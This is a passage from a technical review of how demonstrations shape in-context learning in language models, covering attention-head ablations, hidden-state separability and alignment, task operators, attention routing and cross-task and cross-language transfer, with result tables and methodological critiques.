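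Because of this correlation, removing heads of one type can also remove heads of the other, so a removal experiment that doesn't control for the overlap can give the wrong answer. Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1% and 20% of all heads, starting with the highest-scoring. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. They then repeated the removal of induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The tests used ten demonstrations and 19 tasks, eight of which were new and the rest held back from the search for function-vector heads.

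Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task dataset. If this average covers all the tasks, as the wording suggests, the replacement keeps the head's contribution to the common part g and removes only what is specific to a task or a query. The large drop in accuracy then means that the common contribution of these heads is not enough to keep accuracy high, which is unsurprising when only the demonstrations identify the task. They also tried setting the outputs to zero, as a check on their main result. Comparing the two kinds of removal in prompts that state the task would give an estimate of how much the common contribution matters.

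An experiment in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Removing the top 10% of induction heads from Llama2-70B reduced classification accuracy from 80.57% to 2.50%, while removing as many random heads left it at 79.13%. But the two groups define induction heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt looked for heads that follow repetitions in strings of random tokens. Yang, Cho and colleagues measured how much attention a head at the final colon pays to the labels in the demonstrations. A function-vector head that reads those labels would also count as an induction head by this measure, and the experiment did not exclude such heads from removal. An accuracy of 2.50% is also far below what guessing among the labels would give, so the model must have stopped using the labels almost entirely.

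The same difference in definition explains why Yang, Cho and Inoue find that induction heads resemble recognition heads. They cite Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt report correlated scores and little or no overlap.

The way attention heads develop during training is another hint that pattern-copying is not the main mechanism. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a simple mechanism that helps models acquire a better one.

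### Classes that are separable but misaligned

The hidden-state study by Yang, Cho and colleagues bears most directly on the idea that demonstrations make existing information usable. One of its two measures, separability, is the largest share of hidden states that a flat boundary can put on the correct side, for example with favourable reviews on one side and unfavourable ones on the other. The researchers estimate it by training a simple classifier on half of the hidden states and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

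Alignment describes how well the separation fits the model's final step. Output alignment is the accuracy from applying that step to a given layer's hidden states, skipping the layers in between. Directional alignment is how closely the direction that separates the classes matches w_A − w_B, the difference between the rows for the two labels. One of the study's estimates takes the two main directions in which the hidden states vary and reports the larger of their absolute cosines with w_A − w_B.

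The classes can be separable but not aligned. Suppose two good reviews have hidden states (1, 3) and (−1, 3), two bad reviews have hidden states (1, −3) and (−1, −3), and the model answers "positive" when the first number is above zero. The second number separates the reviews perfectly, but the model gets only half of them right.

In Llama2-70B, eight demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 points, averaged over six datasets, while separability hardly changed. Alignment rose sharply in the later layers. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations again left separability almost unchanged and improved alignment. The other models followed the same pattern, with these accuracies in percent:

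| Model | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.31 | 75.13 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.36 | 74.79 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.30 | 76.20 |

These figures make the gain from alignment look larger than it would be in normal use. Guessing among the allowed labels would give about 39% on these datasets, so an accuracy of 0.3% means the model almost never used one. The zero-shot prompts did not list the labels and gave little indication of them. A film review, for instance, was followed only by "Sentiment:". Most of the gain must therefore come from raising R, which an instruction listing the labels might also have done. CAST's prompts describe the task, and its zero-shot accuracies were mostly far above guessing, so this source of improvement was much smaller there.

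Replacing the labels with symbols separates the meaning of a label from the word for it. When the demonstrations used "@", "#" and "!" for "true", "maybe" and "false", the word "False" appeared among the main directions of the hidden states at layer 24 of 80, but the symbols appeared only around layer 45. The model seems to represent the judgement well before converting it into the required symbol, which looks more like making information usable than acquiring it.

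It is less clear that a fixed vector could have the same effect. Adding g to every hidden state moves them all by the same amount, so it can't change how separable they are at that layer. Nor can it improve directional alignment there. Leaving aside the rescaling before the final step, the difference between the scores of labels A and B becomes

(w_A − w_B) · (h + g) = (w_A − w_B) · h + (w_A − w_B) · g

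The last term is the same for every query. If g is added at the end, it can raise both labels above all other words, or correct a bias towards one of them, but it can't make the model use the second number in the example above. For that, it would have to be added earlier and change how later layers process the query. CAST worked best in the middle layers, which fits this explanation. An experimenter could test it by comparing a last-layer shift added just before the final step with a middle-layer shift added at that layer. If the last-layer shift gave the same gain, the shift would be correcting the format or a bias.

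### A map that the model does not use

Matsutani and colleagues studied a task where the model must work out a hidden map. They place 16 fruits on a four-by-four grid and list the fruits visited on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps, but the model doesn't see the grid. Six pairs such as "lime" and "cucumber" show a move of two steps to the right, and the model has to make the same move from another fruit. A demonstration is a complete solved puzzle, with the fruits in different places. Even the zero-shot prompt contains the six pairs for its own puzzle.

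Solved puzzles improved accuracy in all nine models tested, although they contain no information about where the fruits are in the new puzzle. They also helped when their grids had a different shape from the new puzzle's grid. In both cases the benefit must come from something the puzzles have in common.

To test whether the model had worked out the map, the researchers trained a classifier on the hidden states of the fruits in the walk to predict which fruits are neighbours. Its score is the probability that it ranks a neighbouring pair above a non-neighbouring pair, so chance is 0.5. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the score was 0.761 without demonstrations and 0.740 with 16, so the demonstrations had not made the map any clearer.

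The demonstrations had changed where the model stores the map. For each number of demonstrations, the classifier reads the map from a two-dimensional subspace, and the table shows how much these subspaces overlap (1 means they are identical).

| Layer of 36 | 0 and 16 demonstrations | 16 and 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The shift is largest in the late layers and nearly complete after 16 demonstrations. A classifier trained on hidden states from prompts without demonstrations scored only 0.656 on hidden states from prompts with 16.

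Matsutani and colleagues use the name "shot vector" for the average change in the hidden states of the fruits in the walk. It is almost perpendicular both to a task vector, as noted earlier, and to the subspace that holds the map. Neither result is remarkable by itself, since random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The researchers therefore also rely on the overlaps and the classifiers. Adding one vector to all the hidden states would leave the subspace where it was, so an overlap of 0.19 means that the demonstrations must also change the hidden states of different fruits in different ways. The paper doesn't test adding the shot vector to a zero-shot prompt, so the vector's effect on the answer is unknown.

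To test whether the model uses the map, the researchers erased it from the hidden states and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions by the same amount. The difference in damage grew with 16 demonstrations in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations make the model use the map more.

The paper's figures suggest a more cautious reading. For Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid, erasing the map lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.117 without demonstrations and by 0.106 with 16. Erasing random directions lowered it by 0.221 without demonstrations and by 0.052 with 16. The demonstrations therefore made erasing random directions much less harmful, but barely changed the effect of erasing the map. Erasing random directions became less harmful in all 15 combinations, while erasing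 the map became more harmful in only eight, five of them in the largest model. With demonstrations, the model may use the map more, or it may mainly become less sensitive to disturbance.

Simple elimination explains some of the improvement. The six pairs and the starting fruit use up 13 of the 16 fruits, and the answer is always one of the remaining three. A model that learns from the solved puzzles to avoid fruits it has already seen can get a third of the answers right without any map. Shuffling the walk, which destroys the map, lowered the Qwen models' accuracy only slightly. Elimination doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because accuracy in choosing among the three remaining fruits also rose above one third. The larger commercial models did clearly better with an intact walk, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations.

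Format is not enough here either. Demonstrations with intact walks but random answers worked much worse than correct ones, even though the format was identical.

### Which candidates survive

A push towards a fixed set of labels is the least plausible explanation of the common shift. Labels differ between tasks, so averaging the shifts mostly cancels out that effect. Such a push also can't explain why CAST's gains were so uniform across source tasks whose labels had little to do with the target's. The shift might instead push towards whichever options the prompt lists, but none of these experiments tests that.

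A signal to continue the pattern may well be part of g, since every few-shot prompt has a pattern to continue. But it explains CAST's results poorly, because CAST added its vector to prompts without examples.

Part of any shift measured in practice almost certainly represents the answer format. But function vectors for the same concept can be nearly perpendicular in two different formats, so a shift that represents a format may be common only to tasks that use it. Format also can't explain cases in which CAST replaced one valid answer with another.

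Making information usable would explain such cases, and it fits the evidence on the effects of demonstrations better than the other candidates do, but evidence that a fixed vector can do this is missing. An experimenter could add g to prompts that state the task and list the allowed answers, then measure R, C and the accuracy of a classifier on the hidden states. If C rose but the classifier's accuracy did not, and a matched random control had no such effect, that would be good evidence for this candidate.

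If g carried only format, it would still support the claims that a common part exists and that it helps on other tasks. Whether this counts as task-general learning depends partly on the definition. The model adapts to examples in its prompt, and the adaptation carries over to other tasks, but the model learns only how to present an answer, not how to find one. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is at most a part of task recognition. A sentence such as "Reply with one letter only" might have the same effect, so a fair test of a common shift should include that sentence in the zero-shot prompt.

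## Moving the effect of demonstrations from one task to another

CAST adds the same vector to every question, but on some tasks, most of the effect of demonstrations may depend on what the question contains. Several groups have therefore stored the effect in a form that varies with the input, and some have tested whether it also works on other tasks.

### What a fixed vector leaves out

Woo and colleagues measured how demonstrations change the output of each attention layer at every token of a query and its answer. They then tried to reproduce this change without demonstrations. Adding the average change to each layer's output as a fixed vector gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct an average accuracy of 72.8% on 12 classification tasks, slightly below the 73.5% of the plain zero-shot prompt. Using a matrix for each layer, which computes a different correction for every token from the layer's own activations,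 gave 80.6%. Using both the vectors and the matrices gave 80.7%, compared with 78.6% for demonstrations.

This comparison puts fixed vectors at a disadvantage, because an average over all the tokens of a query and answer may not suit any of them. CAST takes its shift from the last token only. The best of the other vector methods in the same experiment reached 76.6%, so a fixed vector can help with classification. However, that method recovered only about three fifths of the gain from demonstrations.

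The identity of Xiong and colleagues for a single attention head, u = w u′ + b, shows how the change can vary between queries even when the demonstrations always contribute the same thing. To derive it, let Z_D be the sum of e^(s_i) over the demonstration tokens and Z_Q the sum over all the other tokens, where s_i is the head's score for token i and v_i is the token's value vector. The head's output is

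u = [Σ_D e^(s_i) v_i + Σ_Q e^(s_i) v_i] / (Z_D + Z_Q)

If the head could attend only to the other tokens, its output would be

u′ = Σ_Q e^(s_i) v_i / Z_Q

The second sum in u is therefore Z_Q u′. This gives the identity, with w = Z_Q / (Z_D + Z_Q) and b equal to the part of u that comes from the demonstrations.

Here is an example with two demonstration tokens and two query tokens.

| Token | e^s | Attention weight | Value vector |
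|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, first | 3 | 0.3 | (2, 0) |
| Demonstration, second | 1 | 0.1 | (0, 4) |
| Query, first | 4 | 0.4 | (1, 1) |
| Query, second | 2 | 0.2 | (4, −2) |

The query tokens hold 6 of the total 10, so w is 0.6. On their own they would give u′ = (2, 0), and the demonstrations contribute b = (0.6, 0.4). The output is 0.6 × (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.4) = (1.8, 0.4), so the demonstrations change the output from u′ by (−0.2, 0.4).

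Suppose a second query has the same w and b, but u′ = (0, 3). Its output is (0.6, 2.2), a change of (0.6, −0.8), which points in almost the opposite direction to the first query's change. The average of the two changes is (0.2, −0.2). Adding this average to the first query's (2, 0) gives (2.2, −0.2), which is further from the correct (1.8, 0.4) than the unchanged (2, 0) is. Storing w and b instead would give the right output for both queries.

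Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiFICL*, had derived the same formula seven months earlier for models that handle both images and text. Their method trains a small set of artificial demonstration tokens for each head, so that w and b can also change with the query. On questions about images, it scored 0.3 to 2.8 points higher than a rival method in which each head has a fixed direction and only the strength depends on the query. The gains are modest, and the two methods also differ in how they are trained.

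### Task operators

Xiong and colleagues call their stored set of w and b values a task operator. To extract one, they run the model on 32 queries, each preceded by the same eight demonstrations, and average w and b for every head. In the main experiments, the prompts use the template "Input: … Output:". Each fixed token of this template gets its own averages, while the query's tokens share one set and the tokens the model writes share another. They then run the model zero-shot and replace each head's output u′ with w u′ + b.

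The identity is exact for a single query, but the averages are useful only if w and b vary little between queries. In tests with four models and three tasks, the standard deviation of w was less than a tenth of its mean at 81% of the places measured, and the cosine similarity between b vectors for different queries averaged above 0.9 at 92% of them. Operators extracted with different demonstrations of the same task were also similar. The researchers conclude that an operator captures the task rather than the particular demonstrations, but they don't report how similar the operators of different tasks are, so some of the agreement could come from a component that all operators share regardless of task.

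The comparison of operators with task vectors and function vectors used three artificial tasks on lists of 5 to 12 letters. Uppercase turns "e d g a" into "E D G A", Reverse writes the list backwards, and Deduplicate removes repeated letters. On Uppercase, operators reached 100% accuracy in all four models. Task vectors reached 87% to 95%, and function vectors reached more than 93% in three models and 51% in the fourth. The table shows percentage accuracy on the harder tasks, Reverse and Deduplicate, where zero-shot accuracy was always zero.

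| Task and model | Task vector | Function vector | Operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, Qwen3-4B | 1.6 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| Reverse, Qwen3-8B | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Reverse, Llama3.2-3B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 21.9 |
| Reverse, Llama3.1-8B | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| Deduplicate, Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 24.2 |
| Deduplicate, Qwen3-8B | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
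| Deduplicate, Llama3.2-3B | 2.3 | 2.3 | 24.2 | 33.6 |
| Deduplicate, Llama3.1-8B | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.5 |

The correct output for Uppercase also depends on every letter of the input, so this dependence can't alone explain why fixed vectors fail on the other tasks. A more likely reason is that Reverse requires the model to read the list in an unusual order, and Deduplicate requires it to check each letter against those it has already written. For Uppercase, the model can copy the list in order, which it does readily, and change the case as it goes.

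Even then, a fixed vector sometimes works. In Qwen3-8B, the function vector reached about three quarters of the few-shot accuracy on Deduplicate, and it did about as well on average over ten random choices of demonstrations. This fits Todd and colleagues' view that a vector can trigger a computation the model already has. Qwen3-8B may already have a way to remove repeats that the Llama models lack.

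The operators also act on many more tokens than the vectors, an advantage unrelated to responding to the query. When the researchers restricted the Qwen3-4B operator to the template tokens, its accuracy on Reverse fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. They also tried adding a fixed vector for every head at the template tokens, which scored zero on all five simpler tasks, including Uppercase. But a task vector at a single layer reached 92% on Uppercase in the same model, so the failure must come partly from adding so many average changes at once. The results show that operators work better than the vectors tested, but not that every fixed vector would fail.

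The researchers switched off the operator at one layer and token at a time and measured how much this reduced the benefit, to find where the effect of demonstrations is stored. In Llama3.1-8B, the important places for Uppercase were mostly template tokens in a few layers, while those for Reverse were spread over the template and the query. For Deduplicate, they were mainly the tokens the model was writing, especially in the middle layers. Keeping the operator on at only the most important 20% of places preserved nearly all the accuracy on Uppercase and Reverse. In Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on Deduplicate from 65.6% to 82.8%, above the score with demonstrations.

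These differences limit what a shift added at the last token of the prompt could do. It might contain something Uppercase and Reverse have in common, but it would miss the effect that demonstrations of Reverse have at the letters of the query.

### From school arithmetic to harder questions

To test transfer, Xiong and colleagues extracted an operator from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They applied it to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Only the operator came from GSM8K, and the prompts contained the new questions in the usual template. The table gives accuracy in percent.

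| Target and model | Zero-shot | GSM8K operator | Target's own operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 23.6 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 19.0 | 41.8 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama3.2-3B | 24.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 27.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B | 27.6 | 31.6 | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-4B | 17.7 | 21.7 | 33.3 | 37.9 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-8B | 21.2 | 20.7 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
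| GPQA, Llama3.2-3B | 26.3 | 28.8 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| GPQA, Llama3.1-8B | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, the transferred operator more than doubled the accuracy of both Qwen models. In Qwen3-4B, it did exactly as well as the operator extracted from competition problems. On GPQA, it gave Qwen3-4B only eight more correct answers out of 198, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model's own GPQA operator gave 31 more.

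The Llama results are weak, but the demonstrations had little effect to transfer. Real demonstrations raised the two models' scores on MATH-500 by only 2.4 and 1.2 points, and on GPQA they raised one score and lowered the other. Llama3.1-8B's 4-point gain is about one and a half to two standard errors, depending on how many answers changed. The operator is not the cause of the weak results, since it raised the same model's accuracy on GSM8K from 37.9% to 75.8%.

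Xiong and colleagues interpret the MATH-500 result as the transfer of a reusable component of step-by-step reasoning, but their scoring method suggests a simpler explanation. Their program takes whatever follows the first "The answer is" as the model's answer. All the demonstrations end with this phrase, but the zero-shot prompt says only "Let's think step by step." A model gets no credit if it solves the problem but puts the result in a box or writes "So x = 12" instead. It also gets none if it is still working after 512 tokens, and the short solutions in the demonstrations may teach it to finish sooner.

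The scores show signs of this problem. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-8B did worse than the smaller Qwen3-4B on GSM8K (58.8% against 74.5%), and Llama3.1-8B did worse than Llama3.2-3B (37.9% against 58.2%). The larger models are unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B scored 17.7%, below the 25% expected from picking letters at random.

The earlier formula, accuracy = R × C, applies here too, with R as the share of outputs that contain a scorable answer. If C for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 stayed at 60%, raising R from 39% to 85% would account for the whole improvement in accuracy from 23.6% to 51.2%. The researchers don't report R, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from each factor. But eight worked examples are very unlikely to have taught Qwen3-4B enough mathematics to double its score, and an operator from easier problems is even less likely to have done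 so.

The gap on GPQA fits the same explanation. GPQA answers end in the form "The answer is (C)", whereas an operator from GSM8K would make a numeric answer more likely. The gap could also arise because science questions need a different kind of reasoning. Researchers could test how much of each gain remains by adding "End with 'The answer is'" to the zero-shot prompt, allowing longer answers and having someone check a sample by hand.

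### In-Context Routing

Another way to transfer the effect of demonstrations is to change what the model attends to. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) do this with In-Context Routing, which they present in *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing*. The paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*. According to that version's abstract, the method generalises robustly to tasks outside its training data. The figures below come from the 2025 version.

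An attention score is the dot product of a query vector q, from the token that attends, and a key vector k, from the token it attends to. The researchers recorded both vectors at the last token of 30,000 few-shot prompts. The prompts covered five datasets: news topics, film-review sentiment, types of question, common-sense questions and questions about everyday physical tasks. For each layer, they found the eight main directions among the query vectors, p_1 to p_8, and the eight among the key vectors, r_1 to r_8. In a zero-shot run, they add a correction to the score between every pair of tokens:

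new score = old score + γ Σ α_j (q · p_j)(k · r_j)

If only one direction is active, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.8, q · p = 2 and k · r = 1.5, the score rises by 1.2. This multiplies the token's weight by e^1.2, or about 3.3, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

A small neural network, the router, computes the eight α values for each layer and the γ value for each head from a numerical summary of the question. The researchers trained it on 25,000 labelled questions from the same five datasets, without changing the language model. The router acts only on the last third of the layers.

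Pooling several tasks is meant to isolate what they share. If the directions specific to each task are unrelated, they should be weaker in the combined data than directions that appear in every task. This argument is reasonable, but the directions are computed from few-shot prompts without subtracting zero-shot vectors, so they may represent anything common at the end of such prompts, including things the demonstrations did not cause.

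The table shows accuracy in percent on seven datasets that the researchers did not use for training, first zero-shot and then with the router.

| Unseen task | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment, five grades (SST-5) | 25.8 / 38.6 | 31.4 / 41.4 |
| Film-review sentiment, two labels (MR) | 72.2 / 79.8 | 64.4 / 89.4 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 44.4 / 53.4 | 72.4 / 73.2 |
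| Whether one text supports another (CB) | 37.5 / 46.4 | 83.9 / 84.6 |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 63.0 / 68.0 | 92.0 / 95.0 |
| Whether a claim is true (CREAK) | 51.8 / 56.4 | 77.8 / 79.2 |
| School science questions (AI2SciE) | 34.8 / 37.2 | 90.4 / 93.2 |

Accuracy rose in all 14 cases. The researchers took the most probable of the allowed answers as the model's answer, so the gains can't come from the model giving more answers in an acceptable form. They could still come from correcting the model's preference for one label.

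The gains depend heavily on how similar the new task is to the training tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.2 points in Llama2 and 17.5 in Qwen2.5 on the two new sentiment datasets, but by 6.0 and 1.7 points on the other five. Qwen2.5 had little room to improve on some of these five, but it also gained less than 2 points on paraphrases and claims, where it was wrong about a quarter of the time. The new sentiment datasets are also not fully "unseen". MR has the same prompt and labels as SST-2, one of the five training datasets. SST-2 and both new sentiment datasets draw on the same collection of film-review sentences, so the router may have seen some of the test sentences in training.

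Putting demonstrations from the five training datasets in the prompt gave Llama2 an average of 60.5% on the seven tasks, compared with 54.3% for the router. With Qwen2.5, the router averaged 79.4%, compared with 74.0% for the demonstrations.

The best evidence for a shared component comes from a control that CAST's experiment lacked. The researchers replaced the eight extracted directions in Llama2 with eight random ones. In the table below, the "near" tasks are the two sentiment datasets and the paraphrases, and the "far" tasks are the other four.

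| Directions | Training tasks | Near tasks | Far tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 55.4 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| 8 random | 63.9 | 48.1 | 46.7 |
| 4 extracted | 67.8 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| 8 extracted | 67.7 | 57.3 | 52.0 |
| 12 extracted | 53.2 | 54.4 | 43.4 |

With random directions, the router still learned its training tasks fairly well, but its benefit on new tasks disappeared, so the extracted directions must contain something that transfers. But on the far tasks, only the version with eight directions beat the zero-shot prompt. Two of these datasets are small (CB has just 56 test questions), so the gain may be partly due to a lucky choice of the number of directions.

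The results also depend on which datasets are in the pool. When the researchers used only news topics, SST-2 and question types for both the directions and the training, the average on the far tasks was 45.4%, slightly worse than zero-shot. Adding the two multiple-choice datasets raised it to 52.0%. Three of the four far tasks are also multiple-choice. The routers' weights for science questions and for causes and effects resembled their weights for the multiple-choice training sets, while their weights for MR resembled those for SST-2 and question types.

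Xiong and colleagues found In-Context Routing much less effective when they trained it on only 8, 32 or 128 examples of a single task. In Qwen3-8B, it reached at most 42.2% on Deduplicate and 5.5% on translating English words into French, while a task operator made from eight demonstrations reached 65.6% and 67.2%. In Qwen3-4B, In-Context Routing's best results on the same tasks were 13.3% and 6.2%.

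This doesn't contradict the earlier results, since Li, Li and colleagues designed the method to learn from thousands of examples of several tasks. But a shortage of data is probably not the only problem, because another trained method, which generates a new task vector for each query, reached 64.8% on the same translation task with 128 examples. In-Context Routing can only change how much the model attends to tokens already in the prompt. A prompt such as "Input: wait Output:" contains nothing about French, so there may be no useful token to attend to. By contrast, the prompts for the seven unseen datasets listed the possible answers. If this explanation is right, routing can help a model perform a task stated in the prompt but is poorly suited to specifying the task itself.

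### Choosing similar tasks on purpose

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, make task similarity part of their method. They run each demonstration through the model separately and average the last token's attention and MLP outputs over the demonstrations, layer by layer. When the model answers a new query, they mix these averages into its own outputs. For attention, with a as the layer's own output and ā as the stored average, the layer now adds

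β a + λ ā

to the residual stream, and the MLP gets the same treatment with its own β and λ. The formula resembles w u′ + b, but each layer has a single β where an operator has a separate w for each head and kind of token. The researchers fit these four numbers per layer, 128 in all for Llama2-7B, on the demonstrations themselves.

On nine classification tasks, the method raised Llama2-7B's average accuracy from 58.1% to 75.1%, close to the 76.4% it reached with demonstrations in the prompt. Replacing the stored averages with random noise lowered accuracy to 34.6%, so the gain depends on what the averages contain.

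The fitted numbers can be reused with different demonstrations of the same task. Similar tasks end up with similar numbers, so the numbers also act as a label for the task, which the researchers call a task-id. For a new task, they use the task-ids to find related tasks they have already fitted and transfer from those, which they report improves accuracy.

Such an improvement is evidence for transfer between similar tasks, but it provides little evidence about a common part, because the procedure avoids dissimilar tasks. Without this selection, the method's average accuracy on the seven unseen datasets was only 0.2 to 0.3 points above zero-shot in the comparison by Li, Li and colleagues.

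### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

All these experiments use natural tasks, and it is hard to say exactly what any two of them share. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) uses artificial tasks with the same structure. The integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and the sixteen four-digit binary strings each form a circle of 16 items. The tasks for each set are to name the next item, the previous item or the mirror image (0 becomes 15, 1 becomes 14 and so on). The prompts specify the task with instructions rather than demonstrations.

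For the number 3, for example, Shan records the hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the prompt asks for the previous number and subtracts the hidden state when the prompt asks for the next number. She then adds this difference to the hidden state for the letter "i" when the prompt asks for the next letter. The right answer is "j", but if the difference carries the change of operation, the model should move towards "h". Shan chose in advance to pair 3 with "i" rather than its corresponding letter, "d", so the difference can't work just by carrying over the answer for the matching item.

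She fixed the rules before examining the final data. Each of the 36 candidates combined a prompt wording, two sets of items and a change of operation. To pass, a candidate had to work in both directions between the sets, in an initial round and again in a separate confirmation round. Five passed the initial round and three passed the confirmation round, but only one passed both. It changed "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, using the more detailed of the two prompt wordings.

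For this candidate, adding the difference shifted preference from "next" to "previous" by 55% as much as changing the instruction would have. Random vectors of equal length produced about 3%. But the difference for a wrong operation still produced 29%, so about half of the effect was not specific to the right one. Some of this may come from Shan's measure, which compares the probability of the "previous" answer with that of the "next" answer, so a vector that only makes "next" less likely also counts as a shift toward "previous". The right operation's advantage over the wrong one was more than twice as large from numbers to letters as from letters to numbers.

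A candidate counted only if the model did both operations reliably in both sets, so this result does not show 35 failures of transfer. In the confirmation round, Shan could test only the six candidates that met this condition, and three of them passed. None of the six linked letters with binary strings.

The result shows that part of an operation can move between two kinds of symbol in one model. But each item had its own difference, so we can't conclude that a fixed vector would have the same effect.

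### Is transfer general?

Transfer gains are mostly larger between similar tasks. The gains above 10 points came from closely related tasks, such as arithmetic and competition mathematics, or two sets of film reviews. Between less similar tasks, In-Context Routing gained 6.0 points on average in one model and 1.7 in the other. CAST's average gains of 3 to 6 points were about the same size and hardly depended on the source task. All of these results would be consistent with a small general benefit plus a larger one when the tasks are similar. In terms of activation shifts, g would provide the general benefit and s_a, the part specific to the source task, would provide the additional one.

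It is less clear which kind of similarity matters, because the closest pairs of tasks share both their subject and the form of their answers. GSM8K and MATH-500 are both mathematics, and in these experiments the demonstrations for both end with "The answer is" and a result. An experimenter could separate the two factors by extracting one operator from history questions whose answers end with that phrase and another from GSM8K solutions rewritten to end differently, then trying both on MATH-500. If the history operator did as well as the original GSM8K operator, the transfer would have little to do with mathematical reasoning.

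## Moving the effect from one language to another

Transfer between languages should be one of the easier cases, because translating a task changes the words but not what the model has to do. Experiments across languages test two different things. Some researchers take a vector from a task in one language and add it to the same task in another, as Tang and colleagues did with reviews in six languages. Others use a vector that represents a language, such as Swahili, and add it to prompts for any task in that language.

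To see how each kind of vector relates to a common shift, add a term for the language to the earlier formula. For task t in language ℓ,

d_tℓ = g + s_t + r_ℓ + m_tℓ

where g is common to all tasks and languages, s_t depends only on the task, r_ℓ depends only on the language, and m_tℓ is whatever remains. A vector taken from emotion detection in Spanish contains both g and s_t, so s_t alone could explain why it helps with emotion detection in Russian. A language vector is usually the average difference between the same examples in two languages. Both versions contain g and s_t, so the subtraction removes them. Neither kind of vector can therefore show by itself that all tasks have a shift in common.

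### Translating into ten languages

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested whether a function vector for translation depends on the target language. They used three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya) and made separate vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs. They scaled each vector v to the length of the hidden state h:

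h′ = h + α ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

With α = 0.5, for example, the added vector would be half as long as the hidden state.

The test used 120 English words and their translations into Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, and the prompts contained no demonstrations. The researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by probability and compared the correct translation's rank with and without the vector. On average, vectors from a single pair of languages moved the correct word up the ranking in all ten target languages, and they worked best in the middle layers.

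A correct translation can rise in rank without becoming the model's output. Suppose one word rises from 10,000th place to 5,000th and another from second to first. The average improvement is about 2,500 places, almost all of it from the first word, which the model still would not produce. Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese showed the largest improvements, but their words also started furthest down and had the most room to rise. The researchers didn't report how often the model gave the right translation.

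They also scored only the first token of each translation. The tokens that gained most in Tiny Aya include single Hindi letters, so some of the improvement may come from making a script more likely rather than the correct word.

The words that the vector promotes suggest that it makes the model give a word with the same meaning, in whatever language. For "password", Llama's probability of the Spanish "contraseña" rose by 21 percentage points, and those of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words rose by about half a point each. For "fridge", the words that gained most in Gemma include "refrigerator" and its French, Spanish and German equivalents. This interpretation fits a result by Lasnier and colleagues (2026), which Laiyk and colleagues cite, that separate sets of attention heads identify the target language and find the equivalent sentence.

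The ten most important heads were also mostly the same across target languages. Eight of the ten appeared on every list in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya, whereas random lists would rarely have even one head in common. But without the same count for antonyms or verb tenses, we can't tell whether these heads are specific to translation.

The best evidence on that question comes from removing the vector's direction from the hidden states. With u as the vector scaled to length one, the edit is

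h′ = h − α (h · u) u

which removes the component along u completely when α is 1. Translations fell in the ranking, including those into languages that had not supplied the vector. The researchers then ran the edited models on eleven other benchmarks, covering common sense, science and general knowledge. They describe the changes as at most 1 to 2 points. Their results include one larger change, a 3-point drop for Gemma on BoolQ, but in 21 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy stayed the same to the nearest point.

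So the effect is fairly general across languages but specific to translation. This counts somewhat against a large, useful part common to all tasks, since removing a direction that all tasks rely on should have harmed the other benchmarks. However, Laiyk and colleagues don't say whether the benchmark prompts contained demonstrations. If the prompts had none, there was no shift from demonstrations to remove. Removing the direction from few-shot prompts for other tasks would be a better test.

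None of the ten languages is low-resource in the usual sense, though Hindi has much less text online than you would expect from its number of speakers.

### Detecting emotions in five languages

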